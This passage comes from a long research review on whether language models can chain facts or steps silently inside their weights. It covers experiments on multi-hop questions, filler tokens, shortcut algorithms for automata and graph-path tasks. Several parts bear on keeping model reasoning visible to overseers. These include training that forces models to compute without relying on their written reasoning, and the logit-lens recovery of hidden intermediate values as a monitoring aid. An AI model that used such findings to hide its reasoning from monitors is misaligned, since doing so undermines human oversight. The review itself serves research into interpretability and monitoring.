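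Researchers have also tried more abrupt ways to force silent computation. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training data in which correct answers follow reasoning from an unrelated task. For example, the answer to a calendar problem might follow the steps for spelling a word backwards. The written reasoning stays readable, but a model trained this way has to get its answer without relying on it.

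Models may internalise some reasoning without anyone planning it. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that, after training, models maintained their performance on a task when researchers removed their reasoning tokens. Huang and colleagues cite work on self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, where written reasoning became much shorter during training. Both findings could mean that steps moved into the weights, but it could also be that the tasks no longer needed every written step, or that the original reasoning contained a lot of padding.

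A strict schedule may not be necessary either. In another experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, training on a single mixture of long and short written solutions seemed to be enough, without gradually deleting steps. Ordinary text resembles such a mixture, since textbooks spell out steps that research papers skip. Pretraining could therefore teach a model to skip some steps it has seen written out elsewhere. But the experiment used artificial sequences and doesn't show how many steps a model could learn to skip.

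## Whether trained models chain facts silently

Multiplication and parity require no knowledge of the world, but to answer a question like the Tesla one, a model also has to recall each fact from its weights, in the right order and within one pass. The cleanest tests of whether training produces this ability use small models, because researchers can control every fact and question in the training data. Tests on large models are closer to real use, but it is harder to tell what those models were trained on.

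### Small models in an invented world

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, invented a world of 500 people arranged in five tiers. Each person below the top tier had 20 relations, such as instructor or mentor, to randomly chosen people one tier up. The researchers trained a 12-layer model based on GPT-2, starting from random weights, on text that stated every fact separately and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" with their one-word answers. The test questions combined the same facts in ways that the training questions had not.

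For two hops, 20,000 training questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy. The same number left the model close to chance on three and four hops, so the researchers increased it in steps until accuracy passed 80%:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | at most 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

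The model's test accuracy jumped from 6% with one million four-hop training questions to 100% with two million. It can't have been retrieving stored answers, because seven-eighths of the possible questions were not in its training data.

Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Three chain lengths and coarse steps can't establish the exact curve, but another of their tests suggests why longer chains need more questions. When every four-hop question used the same two relations, in the same order, for its first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough. The chain still had four hops, but the number of possible relation sequences had fallen from 160,000 to 400. The researchers conclude that the number of questions needed depends on the number of combinations, not the number of facts in the chain. However, a model could also memorise the fixed first half as a single lookup, which would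 shorten the chain in practice.

Pretraining and model size made little difference to the number of questions needed. A pretrained GPT-2 also needed two million questions to learn four-hop questions. In a smaller world of 250 people, models with up to about 770 million parameters needed as many questions as the small model.

Shorter questions helped mainly when the model trained on them first, in a curriculum that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones. This cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from two million to 100,000. Counting the 132,000 shorter questions, the total fell to about a ninth. The requirement still grew with length, from 40,000 questions for three hops to 100,000 for four. When the shorter questions were mixed in from the start, four hops still took two million. The theorem by Wang and colleagues gives the same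 guarantee for mixed data as for a curriculum, so that guarantee may depend on the task or on the proportions of the mixture.

To find out how the model answered, Yao and colleagues replaced its hidden state at the last position with one from a question that differed in a single bridge entity. Replacing the first bridge mattered most in the first layer, the second mainly in layers two and three, and later bridges in higher layers, which showed that the model was following the chain one hop at a time.

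Shallower models had trouble with longer chains. In the smaller world, models needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy on two-hop questions, four layers for three hops and five for four. The doubling construction could in principle handle four hops in three layers, but the trained three-layer model got only 38% of four-hop questions right, so training seems to have found the slower method.

The researchers also prove that, in the worst case,

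layers ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

where k is the number of hops, p the number of bits per entry, d the width of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on the person in the question. With 16-bit numbers, the divisor for their 12-layer model is about 1.2 million, so the theorem would allow a single layer for a million hops. The evidence for roughly one layer per hop comes from the experiments.

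### Where the second fact has to be

A silent chain works only if the second fact is available in a later layer than the one where the first hop ends, as with the table of elements in the Tesla question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) estimates how often this would happen by chance. If each fact were stored in one randomly chosen place, two facts would be in the right order half the time. By the same reasoning, three facts would be in order one time in six, and four one time in 24. These figures are pessimistic because a model may store copies of a fact in several layers.

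An experiment in *Hopping Too Late* provides direct evidence that some chains fail for this reason. Copying a hidden state from a late layer back to an early one corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers, according to Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) in *Reading Between the Dots*. In those cases the model had the information it needed, but in too late a layer to use it.

Training has to put the facts in the right layers. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues studied how this happens during grokking, when a network begins to generalise only long after it has fit its training data. Their small transformers learned to chain two facts, with the first hop in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones. But Balesni and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as brittle, because they failed on examples unlike those in training. The storage condition may explain these failures,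 since nothing in training pushes gradient descent to put a copy of a fact in the upper layers if no training question uses that fact as its second hop.

### Teaching large models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues trained large models on 693 invented trios of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace. The models learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay, for example, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born, with some answers written out step by step and others given at once. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts in training, and the researchers kept the two-hop question for the test. Every question appeared in 30 different wordings.

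Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could usually combine them in writing. When they had to answer immediately, without writing out the steps, they performed at chance. The two open models showed no partial success either, since they gave the correct city about as much probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

To enforce the storage condition, the researchers then trained facts about spouses into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B, and facts about birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, before training the whole model on two-hop questions. The model still failed. They also added a training target meant to make the hidden state in layer 10 represent the spouse. The model learned to do this for the trios whose two-hop questions it had seen, but not for the others.

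One possible reason is that the models were trained on too few two-hop questions about each fact. In the two-hop training data of Yao and colleagues, each fact that could serve as a second hop did so in about ten questions on average. Among the invented trios, each fact appeared in at most one two-hop question, not counting rewordings, and the facts in the test appeared in none. Memorising 450 answers may be easier than learning to chain facts. Balesni and colleagues mention this limitation and cite Boshi Wang and colleagues' finding that the ratio of two-hop to single facts is crucial. They add that it isn't clear whether ordinary pretraining data has a suitable ratio.

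Llama 3 8B did better when both facts about a trio appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of chaining, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a direct link between them. The model also did better when the prompt listed the facts among those of ten other trios. It then had to combine them silently, but it could find them in the prompt through attention instead of recalling them from its weights.

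The best evidence for silent chaining came from pairing an invented fact with a real one. For example, fine-tuning taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. A two-hop question then asked for a real property of her favourite language, such as its creator or release year. No pretraining document could have linked her to the answer. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, far above chance. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could have combined.

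Balesni and colleagues suspect that failures arise when a model represents the bridge in a form suited to output but not to looking up the next fact. During training, "Hay" is the answer to one question and the starting point of another, and nothing makes the two representations match. But Scala also had to be both an answer and a starting point, and the chain sometimes worked. The researchers don't explain the difference. They tested the mixed pairs only on Llama 3 8B, so it is unknown how GPT-4o would have done with one real fact.

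### Real facts without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues made the strictest checks for shortcuts in questions about real facts, and gave their 7,232 filtered questions to 41 models. GPT-4o combined 93% of the pairs of facts it knew when it could write out its steps, but only 7.6% when it had to answer immediately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined 8.4% when answering immediately.

These averages hide a large gap between types of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined 82.6% of the pairs and GPT-4o 84.5%. When the bridge was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born, they combined 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall scores mainly reflect performance on years, because years are the bridge in 6,975 of the questions and countries in only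 166.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models more often learn facts about countries together. In a separate test, Mistral 7B also represented the bridge in its hidden states more often when the bridge was a country. A university's country may also be so closely tied to its name that the model recalls the country while reading. The question would then need little more than one lookup.

More recent models do much better when the bridge is a number. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which adding 300 filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. His questions, from January 2026, include the Tesla question. Most first ask for a number, such as an atomic number or an age at death, then use it to select an element, a US state or the winner of an award in a particular year. A third hop might ask for the state's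 motto or the winner's year of birth.

In Greenblatt's tests, always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score less than 5%. He chose facts that seemed unlikely to appear together, and left out steps so familiar that the wording practically gives away the bridge, such as "17th US president". Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 97% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so neither missing knowledge nor ambiguous questions can explain much of the failure. Unlike Yang and colleagues, though, he didn't search a training corpus for documents that mention both ends of a chain.

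| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, with filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 answered about 10% of two-hop questions correctly and 4% of three-hop questions. Later models weren't always better, since Opus 4 outscored Opus 4.5. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

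The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Gemini's written reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt started each answer for the model and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Gemini might still have produced some written reasoning that wasn't returned, and he put the chance of a serious overestimate at slightly under 10%.

If facts were stored at random, a model would be expected to score 50% on two hops, 17% on three and 4% on four. Gemini 3 Pro's scores without filler come close to these figures. This may be a coincidence, because Opus 4 scored far lower on two hops. But two related tests also suggest that the main problem is reaching the facts, not a lack of layers.

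In the first, the prompt contained a table for each hop, so the model could look up every fact there. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions, provided that the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. The model therefore has enough layers for four simple lookups in a row. Attention can retrieve a fact in the prompt at every layer, whereas a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

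The second test asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death. A model can recall both numbers in parallel, and Opus 4.5 got 86% of the sums right. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its score fell to 7%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89% to 36%. Both models can easily match a given atomic number to its element, but here the lookup could begin only after two recalls and an addition. By then, the computation may already have passed the layers that do the lookup.

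### Filler tokens

Filler tokens help with chains of facts, which is surprising because they can't solve the storage problem or raise the limit on serial steps. They give a model more positions but no way to pass results from late layers back to early ones.

Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing the written reasoning of older commercial models with dots gave no improvement. In another, small transformers learned to use such filler, but only after training on written solutions that they could work through in parallel.

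In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that newer models benefit from filler tokens without any such training. Claude Opus 4.5's score on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems rose from 45% to 51% when the question was followed by a count to 300. Dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well, as did repeating the problem five times. Claude 3 Opus was the first model with a measurable gain. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gained nothing on a separate set of arithmetic problems. Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on that set from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. Greenblatt notes that these results don't settle whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic.

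In July 2026, Brauer and colleagues found that filler improved performance on a wider range of tasks in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task asks for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, so the model has to identify the city first. With filler, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%. On systems of equations, where every value comes from the prompt, scores roughly doubled, to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and 36% for Kimi K2. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5 with sums and equations when the researchers suppressed the written reasoning it had been trained to produce. The filler had to come after the question, because earlier positions can't use information from later ones.

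Because these models are open, the researchers could examine the hidden states at the filler dots with the logit lens. This method applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the tokens it makes most likely. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled facts, the first number was most readable near the start of the filler and the second further along. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer if the model answered correctly. In wrong answers both numbers were present without the sum, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

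An automated procedure could recover such intermediate values without being given the right answers. It collected the tokens the lens ranked highly across layers and positions, removed those common to all examples, and gave the top 50 to another language model to interpret. With the best interpreting model, it found the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases. This is encouraging for monitoring silent reasoning, but each task was chosen to have clear intermediate values, and the researchers knew what kind of value to expect.

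To check whether the model was using this information, Brauer and colleagues replaced what it had stored at the filler positions with what it had stored there for another question. The two questions asked the model to add the same number to different recalled facts. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the candidates and became the model's output in 13% of cases. Information at the filler positions therefore influences the answer but doesn't fully determine it.

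Filler computation doesn't look much like written reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for a system of equations, each value appeared in its hidden states just before the model wrote it. When it was given filler dots instead, values from earlier steps appeared in lower layers and values from later steps in higher layers, as they did when the model answered at once, but they were spread over more positions. The extra positions may give the model several places to recall and hold intermediate values, so that more of them are available for the next step. That could make a short silent chain more reliable without allowing a longer one.

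### General chaining or familiar combinations

The evidence for hop-by-hop lookup comes mostly from two-hop questions and from models trained on invented facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on real questions with up to four hops. They copied hidden states into a different prompt and recorded which entity the model named. On two-hop questions, the bridge was readable in lower layers than the answer, as expected from hop-by-hop lookup. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the end of the question around layer 4, on average. The first bridge became readable only between layers 5 and 6, at the name of the person or thing the question starts from.

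Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't follow a strict chain on such questions. They propose that the lower layers recall many related entities at once, including possible answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. An answer that appears in the lower layers would then be more like a tentative guess.

Shortcuts could produce the same pattern, because a model can use a memorised link or a good guess without first working out the bridge. The researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly and for which it knew each individual fact, but this doesn't rule out either shortcut. By their counts, Llama 3 8B answered 41% of the four-hop questions whose individual facts it knew, the same share as for three hops. Gemini 3 Pro, a much later and stronger model, was at or near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, is therefore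 unlikely to have completed so many four-hop chains without shortcuts.

A model can also use both two-hop reasoning and shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues, who traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-hop circuits alongside shortcut ones. A correct answer may therefore draw on both, and the mixture may vary from question to question.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, examined how much a model's ability to combine facts depends on what it saw in pretraining. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The pretraining text contained single facts about everyone, but it included combined statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one of two groups. The two groups had no friends or enemies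 in common. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the people in the group with combined statements.

In the best version, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter of the first group, but only 1% of those about the second. It still recalled 82% of the single facts about the second group, so missing facts weren't the cause. Accuracy on three-hop questions was about 1% for everyone. A second design, based on Llama, gave almost the same results.

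Combined statements written as ordinary sentences raised two-hop accuracy in the first group to 54% when they left the friend unnamed, but accuracy stayed at 2% when they always named the friend. Seeing the intermediate step written out therefore didn't teach the model to do that step silently, at least in this setting. The model has to predict the birthday without the friend's name only when the text omits it.

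Even the 76% may include some recall, because pretraining included combined statements about the same people. Karmim and colleagues suspect the model learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method. They also conclude that silent chaining requires exposure to combined facts. But Llama 3 8B could sometimes chain from Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to the creator of Scala, even though she had never appeared in a combined fact.

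The experiments are easier to reconcile if the fact that needs practice is the second one:

| Experiment | Earlier use of the first fact in a chain | Earlier use of the second fact in a chain | Accuracy on two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | yes | yes | 99.9% |
| Balesni and colleagues, one real fact | no | probably | about 20% |
| Balesni and colleagues, two invented facts | no | no | chance |
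| Karmim and colleagues, second group | no | no | about 1% |

This pattern fits the storage condition. The model can use a new first fact from any layer with enough layers above it, but the second fact has to be available in those later layers. Pretraining text probably contains many sentences that state facts about Scala while identifying it only by a description, such as the language a piece of software is written in. Gradient descent on such sentences would favour making those facts available in higher layers. Karmim and colleagues also cite an earlier study, using symbols instead of sentences, in which models generalised the second hop only if they had seen it in combined questions.

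The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the four experiments differ in many other ways. A direct test would teach one model two sets of invented facts, use only one set as the second fact in chains during training, and then pair both sets with new first facts. If the hypothesis is right, a model can silently combine facts it has never seen together, but only if training has already used the second fact in chains. A model that had just learned two separate facts would usually have to write out the intermediate answer.

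## When the weights hold the answer but not the steps

According to the argument from room, gradient descent will favour good step-by-step algorithms inside the weights. But a preference for answering silently could instead produce a model that reaches the answer without working through those steps. A model can store the finished answer to each question, learn an algorithm that reaches the same output in far fewer sequential steps, or arrange stored facts so that a single comparison replaces a chain of lookups. Any of these can fit the training data as well as a silent chain of steps would.

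### Storing finished answers

The memorised link from Tesla to radon is the simplest case, and the strict tests of fact chaining are designed to exclude it. Storing answers works well when there are few distinct questions, but every new combination needs its own entry. If 100 people in turn flip a light switch or leave it alone, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences, which is more than any network could store individually.

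A compromise is to memorise short runs of inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that a network could process a sequence of T inputs with √T layers that each cover √T inputs. For 100 people, that is ten layers, each with a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. In the cup problem with 60 permitted moves, each table would need 60¹⁰ patterns, or about 6 × 10¹⁷. Memorised runs can therefore replace some steps in a simple task, but the tables soon become impractically large as the number of possible moves grows.

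### Shallower algorithms

The light switch and the cups are both automata, systems with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them:

new state = δ(old state, input)

A recurrent network can follow this rule directly, one input at a time. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it computes the same states with depth that grows more slowly than the length of the input sequence. A shortcut in this sense can be right on every input sequence, unlike a guess or a memorised link.

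They use the doubling construction to prove that such shortcuts exist for every automaton with finitely many states. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input, because they break down into counters and simple memory cells that attention can compute in parallel. The cup problem probably needs more layers as the input grows.

The shallow method can be quite different from working through each step. For example, suppose each input moves a walker one square left or right along a corridor, and a wall at either end blocks any move beyond it. Instead of updating the walker's position after every move, the shallow method finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up the moves since then. A transformer can do this in two layers, however long the corridor or the walk.

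Training does find shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The models saw at most a million sequences, far too few for them to have memorised every possible one. In a model trained on the corridor, some attention heads summed over all earlier moves and others picked out the walls, much as in the theoretical construction. The researchers don't claim that the trained networks match their constructions in detail.

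The training data helped the models a lot, though. They learned to output the state after every input, so each sequence of 100 also contained a one-step problem, a two-step problem and so on. As the researchers hid more of these states in a version of the cup problem, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, kept learning. Even with every state supplied, training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they continued.

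The shallow solutions also failed on unfamiliar inputs. For the light switch, the models seem to count all the flips and then classify the total as odd or even, which they have to learn separately for each number. Among a million random sequences in which each person has a 50% chance of flipping the switch, about 40 contain 70 or more flips, and almost certainly none contains 90. A model trained on such data would therefore almost certainly never see a count of 90, and accuracy did fall as the share of flips moved away from one half. A procedure that updates the switch after each person doesn't use the count, so an unusual count doesn't affect it.

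Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped, but didn't solve the problem. Training the transformer to write out each state and attend mainly to recent tokens did. It then followed the automaton step by step and stayed perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on unusual proportions of flips. Without written steps, the same architecture had learned a different, more fragile method instead of this serial one.

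### A graph that defeats next-token training

The path-star graph is a test case for a more surprising alternative. In this graph, many separate paths of equal length branch out from a central node. The model is given the last node of one path, called the leaf, and must write the path from the centre to that leaf. The simple solution is to follow the links back from the leaf and reverse the result, as in the earlier task of finding a path through a tree.

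Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task to make next-token training fail. In their version, every prompt contains a new graph as a shuffled list of links, along with the centre and the leaf. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues reproduced the failure in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026). Their models did no better than chance, even on small graphs of 2, 10 and 20 paths.

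The failure develops in two stages. During training, the model receives the correct earlier nodes of the path, so it can predict every node after the first by finding the previous node in the list of links and copying the one that follows it. Once the model learns this trick, which happens quickly, the later nodes contribute almost nothing to the loss, and the model learns nothing more from them about how to find the path.

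Only the first node is left to learn. To choose it, the model has to trace the whole path back from the leaf before it writes anything, and training doesn't reward tracing part of the way, so the gradient is as uninformative here as in the chains of hidden tables. The model ends up memorising the first node for the training graphs. On a new graph it picks a path at random and follows it, so with 20 paths it reaches the right leaf about 5% of the time.

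Writing out steps helps only if they come in a useful order. The model fails here even though it writes out the entire path, because the hard decision comes before the written steps. It succeeds when it is allowed to write the path from the leaf to the centre instead, because each node it writes supplies what it needs for the next.

### The same graph in the weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues then moved the graph from the prompt into the weights. They fixed one large graph and trained a 12-layer transformer on its links, each written as a pair of nodes in both directions. The training data also included full paths for 75% of the leaves. For the other 25%, the model saw every link but never the full path. At test time, it received only the leaf and a few filler tokens.

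The graphs were far larger than the ones the model had failed on when they were given in the prompt. One had 5,000 paths of length 5, another had 10,000 paths of length 6 (about 50,000 nodes), and a third had 10,000 paths of length 10. A random guess at the first node of a path would be right once in 5,000 or 10,000 attempts, depending on the graph. The transformer's accuracy on the unseen paths ranged from far above chance to 100%. Mamba also succeeded.

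The later nodes don't seem to have taught the model to work backwards from the leaf. If they had, it should have learned the end of the path first and the beginning last, but it learned the nodes in no particular order. When the researchers trained the model with only the first node in the loss, it still predicted that node on unseen paths, with 100% accuracy in the best cases.

If the links were stored as separate facts, this would require a chain of up to ten lookups, with feedback only on the result. The training paths share only the centre node with the test paths. They all have the same length, so the data includes single links and full paths but no chains of two, three or four hops. The theory of hidden tables suggests that learning such a chain should be very slow. It doesn't strictly rule it out, because most such proofs show only that some function in a large family is hard to learn,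 as Noroozizadeh and colleagues note.

### Distance in place of lookups

The embeddings, which are the vectors that the model assigns to the nodes at the input, offer a better explanation. There are two ways to store a link between nodes u and v. In associative storage, every node has an arbitrary vector Φ, and a separate matrix W records which nodes go together:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

In geometric storage, the vectors themselves carry the information:

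score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

This score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Associative storage reveals only direct links, so the model has to look up one link after another to get from a leaf to the start of its path. Geometric storage can also put nodes close together that no direct link joins.

Suppose the vectors for all the nodes on a path point in roughly the same direction, and each path has a different direction. To find the first node, the model only needs to pick the centre's neighbour whose vector is closest in direction to the leaf's. This takes one comparison, whether the path has five nodes or ten, and doesn't use the nodes in between.

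The trained models had this kind of arrangement. On average, the vector for a leaf was closer to the vector for the first node of its own path than to those for the first nodes of other paths. The pattern appeared even in a model trained only on single links. Further training on first nodes briefly brought such a model to high accuracy on unseen paths before its accuracy fell. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their starting values and trained the rest of the transformer, it failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data, whereas the ordinary model had begun to improve within about 2,000. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the model can't easily learn to chain stored links and that its success depends on the geometry.

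Linear algebra explains how training on single links can reveal which nodes are several links apart. Let A be a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share a link and a 0 for every other pair. A^ℓ, the product of ℓ copies of A, counts the routes of ℓ links between each pair. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of values across the nodes that multiplication by A only rescales. It is also an eigenvector of A^ℓ, with its scaling factor raised to the power ℓ. If one pattern has a factor of 2 and another a factor of 1, the first outweighs the second by 2⁶ = 64 to 1 over six links.

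A few strong patterns therefore account for most of the long-range structure. Embeddings that keep only these patterns place nodes according to their wider surroundings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in small two-layer networks. For a ring of 15 nodes, a network with 100 dimensions used only two, which is enough to lay the nodes out in a circle.

On this account, the model joins the links mostly during training, over many small updates, so little computation remains for the forward pass when someone asks about a leaf. This is more than memorisation, because the model has learned something that wasn't stated in its training data, but it hasn't learned to follow a path.

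### Why the geometry forms

Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't say why training prefers the geometry to a plain table of links. They tested four natural explanations and found evidence against each:

| Possible reason for the geometry | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Questions about whole paths reward it | It forms when the model trains only on single links |
| The network has no capacity for a table | Small networks with frozen embeddings store every link in a table |
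| Gradient descent finds a table more slowly | In wide networks on small graphs, a table takes two updates and the geometry 100 or more |
| The geometry is more compact | For graphs with about as many links as nodes, neither is much more compact |

The result in the last row is hard to reconcile with the idea that training compresses its data. By the researchers' rough count, which ignores constant factors, a lookup table for 10,000 paths of length 6 needs about 16 bits per node to store each link in one direction, while the geometry needs about 34.

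Their analysis of two-layer networks shows how the geometry can arise, but these networks can't store an ordinary table, so the analysis can't show why the geometry forms instead of a table when both are possible. In one small network, however, larger starting values for the embeddings and a low learning rate produced an ordinary table. Raising the learning rate or penalising large weights produced a geometry again. How a model stores facts can thus depend on settings unrelated to the facts themselves.

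No one knows how far this extends beyond artificial graphs. On graphs that branch again at every node, the transformer still did better than chance, but it had much more trouble when the test paths came from branches it had never seen in path questions. On the large path-star graphs, it also failed unless the training data gave each link in both directions, whereas ordinary text often states a fact in only one direction.

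Chains of facts are a further problem for the geometric explanation, because the answer depends on which relations the chain contains and in what order. The teacher of Jennifer's instructor and the instructor of Jennifer's teacher are both two links away from Jennifer, so distance alone can't distinguish them. The models that Yao and colleagues trained on such questions represented the bridge entities one after another, as hop-by-hop lookup requires. So geometry is most plausible as a shortcut for questions about what belongs with what, and less plausible for questions like the Tesla one.

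### Heuristics or search

A 2022 forum post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, gives a general reason to expect this kind of solution. Search here means a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best one. The post responds to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argued that training tends to favour compact models, and that a search procedure with a simple goal is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. For example, a chess program that searches for good moves is much shorter than a list of the right move in every position.

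The post objects that short programs can be extremely slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is one of the shortest sorting programs, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Programmers value short code because it saves them time, whereas gradient descent adjusts a computation whose size is already fixed. The post's illustrative figures are at most 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Every candidate that a search evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better direct response. The post therefore expects training to produce something closer to "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

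Serial reasoning doesn't always involve search. The Tesla question requires two lookups, which take little computation, but no comparison of candidates. The fixed budget still limits long chains, and this reverses the argument from room. Most of a transformer's room is in its width, and even the largest Gemma 3 has only 62 layers. Width helps a model store facts and compare many things at once, but a serial algorithm needs depth. More weights may therefore give gradient descent more ways to avoid long chains of steps.

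One commenter replied that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so a random starting point tends to lead to them even if nothing explicitly rewards short descriptions. The post's author doubted this and thought gradient descent favours functions with a small norm (a measure of numerical size), which needn't have short descriptions. Neither offered an experiment that would settle the question for large models.

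The best reply is another commenter's argument that a bundle of heuristics couldn't build a steam engine without a long process of trial and error to acquire the right ones, whereas people can work out how to build things nobody has built before. The post partly concedes this, accepting that training might well produce search in mazes that change at random, where there are few regularities to exploit. As tasks become more varied, each heuristic covers a smaller share of them, and a general procedure becomes a better use of the same weights. Kasetty and colleagues' compression account makes a similar prediction for facts.

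The experiments only partly support this reply. In Yao and colleagues' invented world, models trained on many varied questions did learn to look up answers hop by hop. The automata tasks had far more variety, with at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in the simplest cases, yet models still learned methods that didn't follow the sequence one input at a time. With enough variety, a model can't store every answer, but it can still avoid serial reasoning if a shallow algorithm covers all the cases.

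### What this does to PREFERENCE

PREFERENCE is only the claim that training favours the silent route. The original argument is about step-by-step algorithms in the weights, so it requires a stronger claim. If a model learns to answer correctly without writing out its reasoning, this is direct evidence only that training favours some silent computation, or that such computation is enough. It is evidence of silent reasoning only if the computation derives the answer through intermediate results.

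The swap experiments on Claude are better evidence of serial reasoning than any accuracy score, because they showed the model using an intermediate result. The path-star models could reach perfect accuracy, but this is weaker evidence, since comparing two vectors could be enough to solve the task.

The internalised multiplication model is an intermediate case. It derives its answers, but not by following the written steps it learned from, so a model can compute an answer internally without reproducing a written chain of thought.

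A fair test of PREFERENCE would need a task that has no easy shortcut and whose steps fit within the model's layers, and the model would have to be free to write those steps out. On most of the tasks here, either a shallow method was available or the training format determined where the computation took place. Success on them is consistent with a bias towards whatever the architecture computes easily, which may be serial reasoning for short chains but usually isn't for long ones.

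## How pretraining and reinforcement learning credit hidden states and written tokens

Whether a model learns to write out its steps, when it is free to omit them, depends on which parts of its behaviour the training signal can reach. In pretraining, the gradient from a later token reaches the hidden states at earlier positions but not the choice of earlier tokens, whereas in reinforcement learning the training signal reaches both.

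### What the loss on a later word can change

The pretraining loss for a text of T tokens is

loss = −log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

where every x comes from the training text. Suppose the text is "Tesla's age at death is the atomic number of radon". The model predicts "radon" from the hidden state at "of", which draws on earlier hidden states through attention. If the prediction is poor, backpropagation follows the error along these attention links and can change the weights so that the position of "death" makes 86 easier to read. The loss on one word therefore trains silent computation at earlier positions.

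Now suppose the text spells out the step: "Tesla died at 86. Element 86 is radon." The loss on the first "86" trains the model to predict that number, and the loss on "radon" trains it to name an element whose number it has just read. But neither loss trains the model to write "86" as a way of making "radon" easier to predict, because the number is in the text whatever probability the model gives it.

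Pretraining thus credits hidden states for helping to predict later tokens, but credits a written token only for matching the training text. This difference is the best argument for PREFERENCE during pretraining. How much it matters depends on how strongly the extra credit shapes the hidden states, and on how often the training text already contains the reasoning steps.

### Computing now for a word to come

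Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured the effect of this forward-looking credit in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In a 64-token text, the loss at each position can adjust the computation at that position (64 gradient terms in total) and at every earlier position (another 2,016). The extra terms could teach a model to compute things that don't help predict the next token but do help predict later ones, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. A model might also help its later predictions by accident, because what is useful for the next token is often useful for later ones too. They call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

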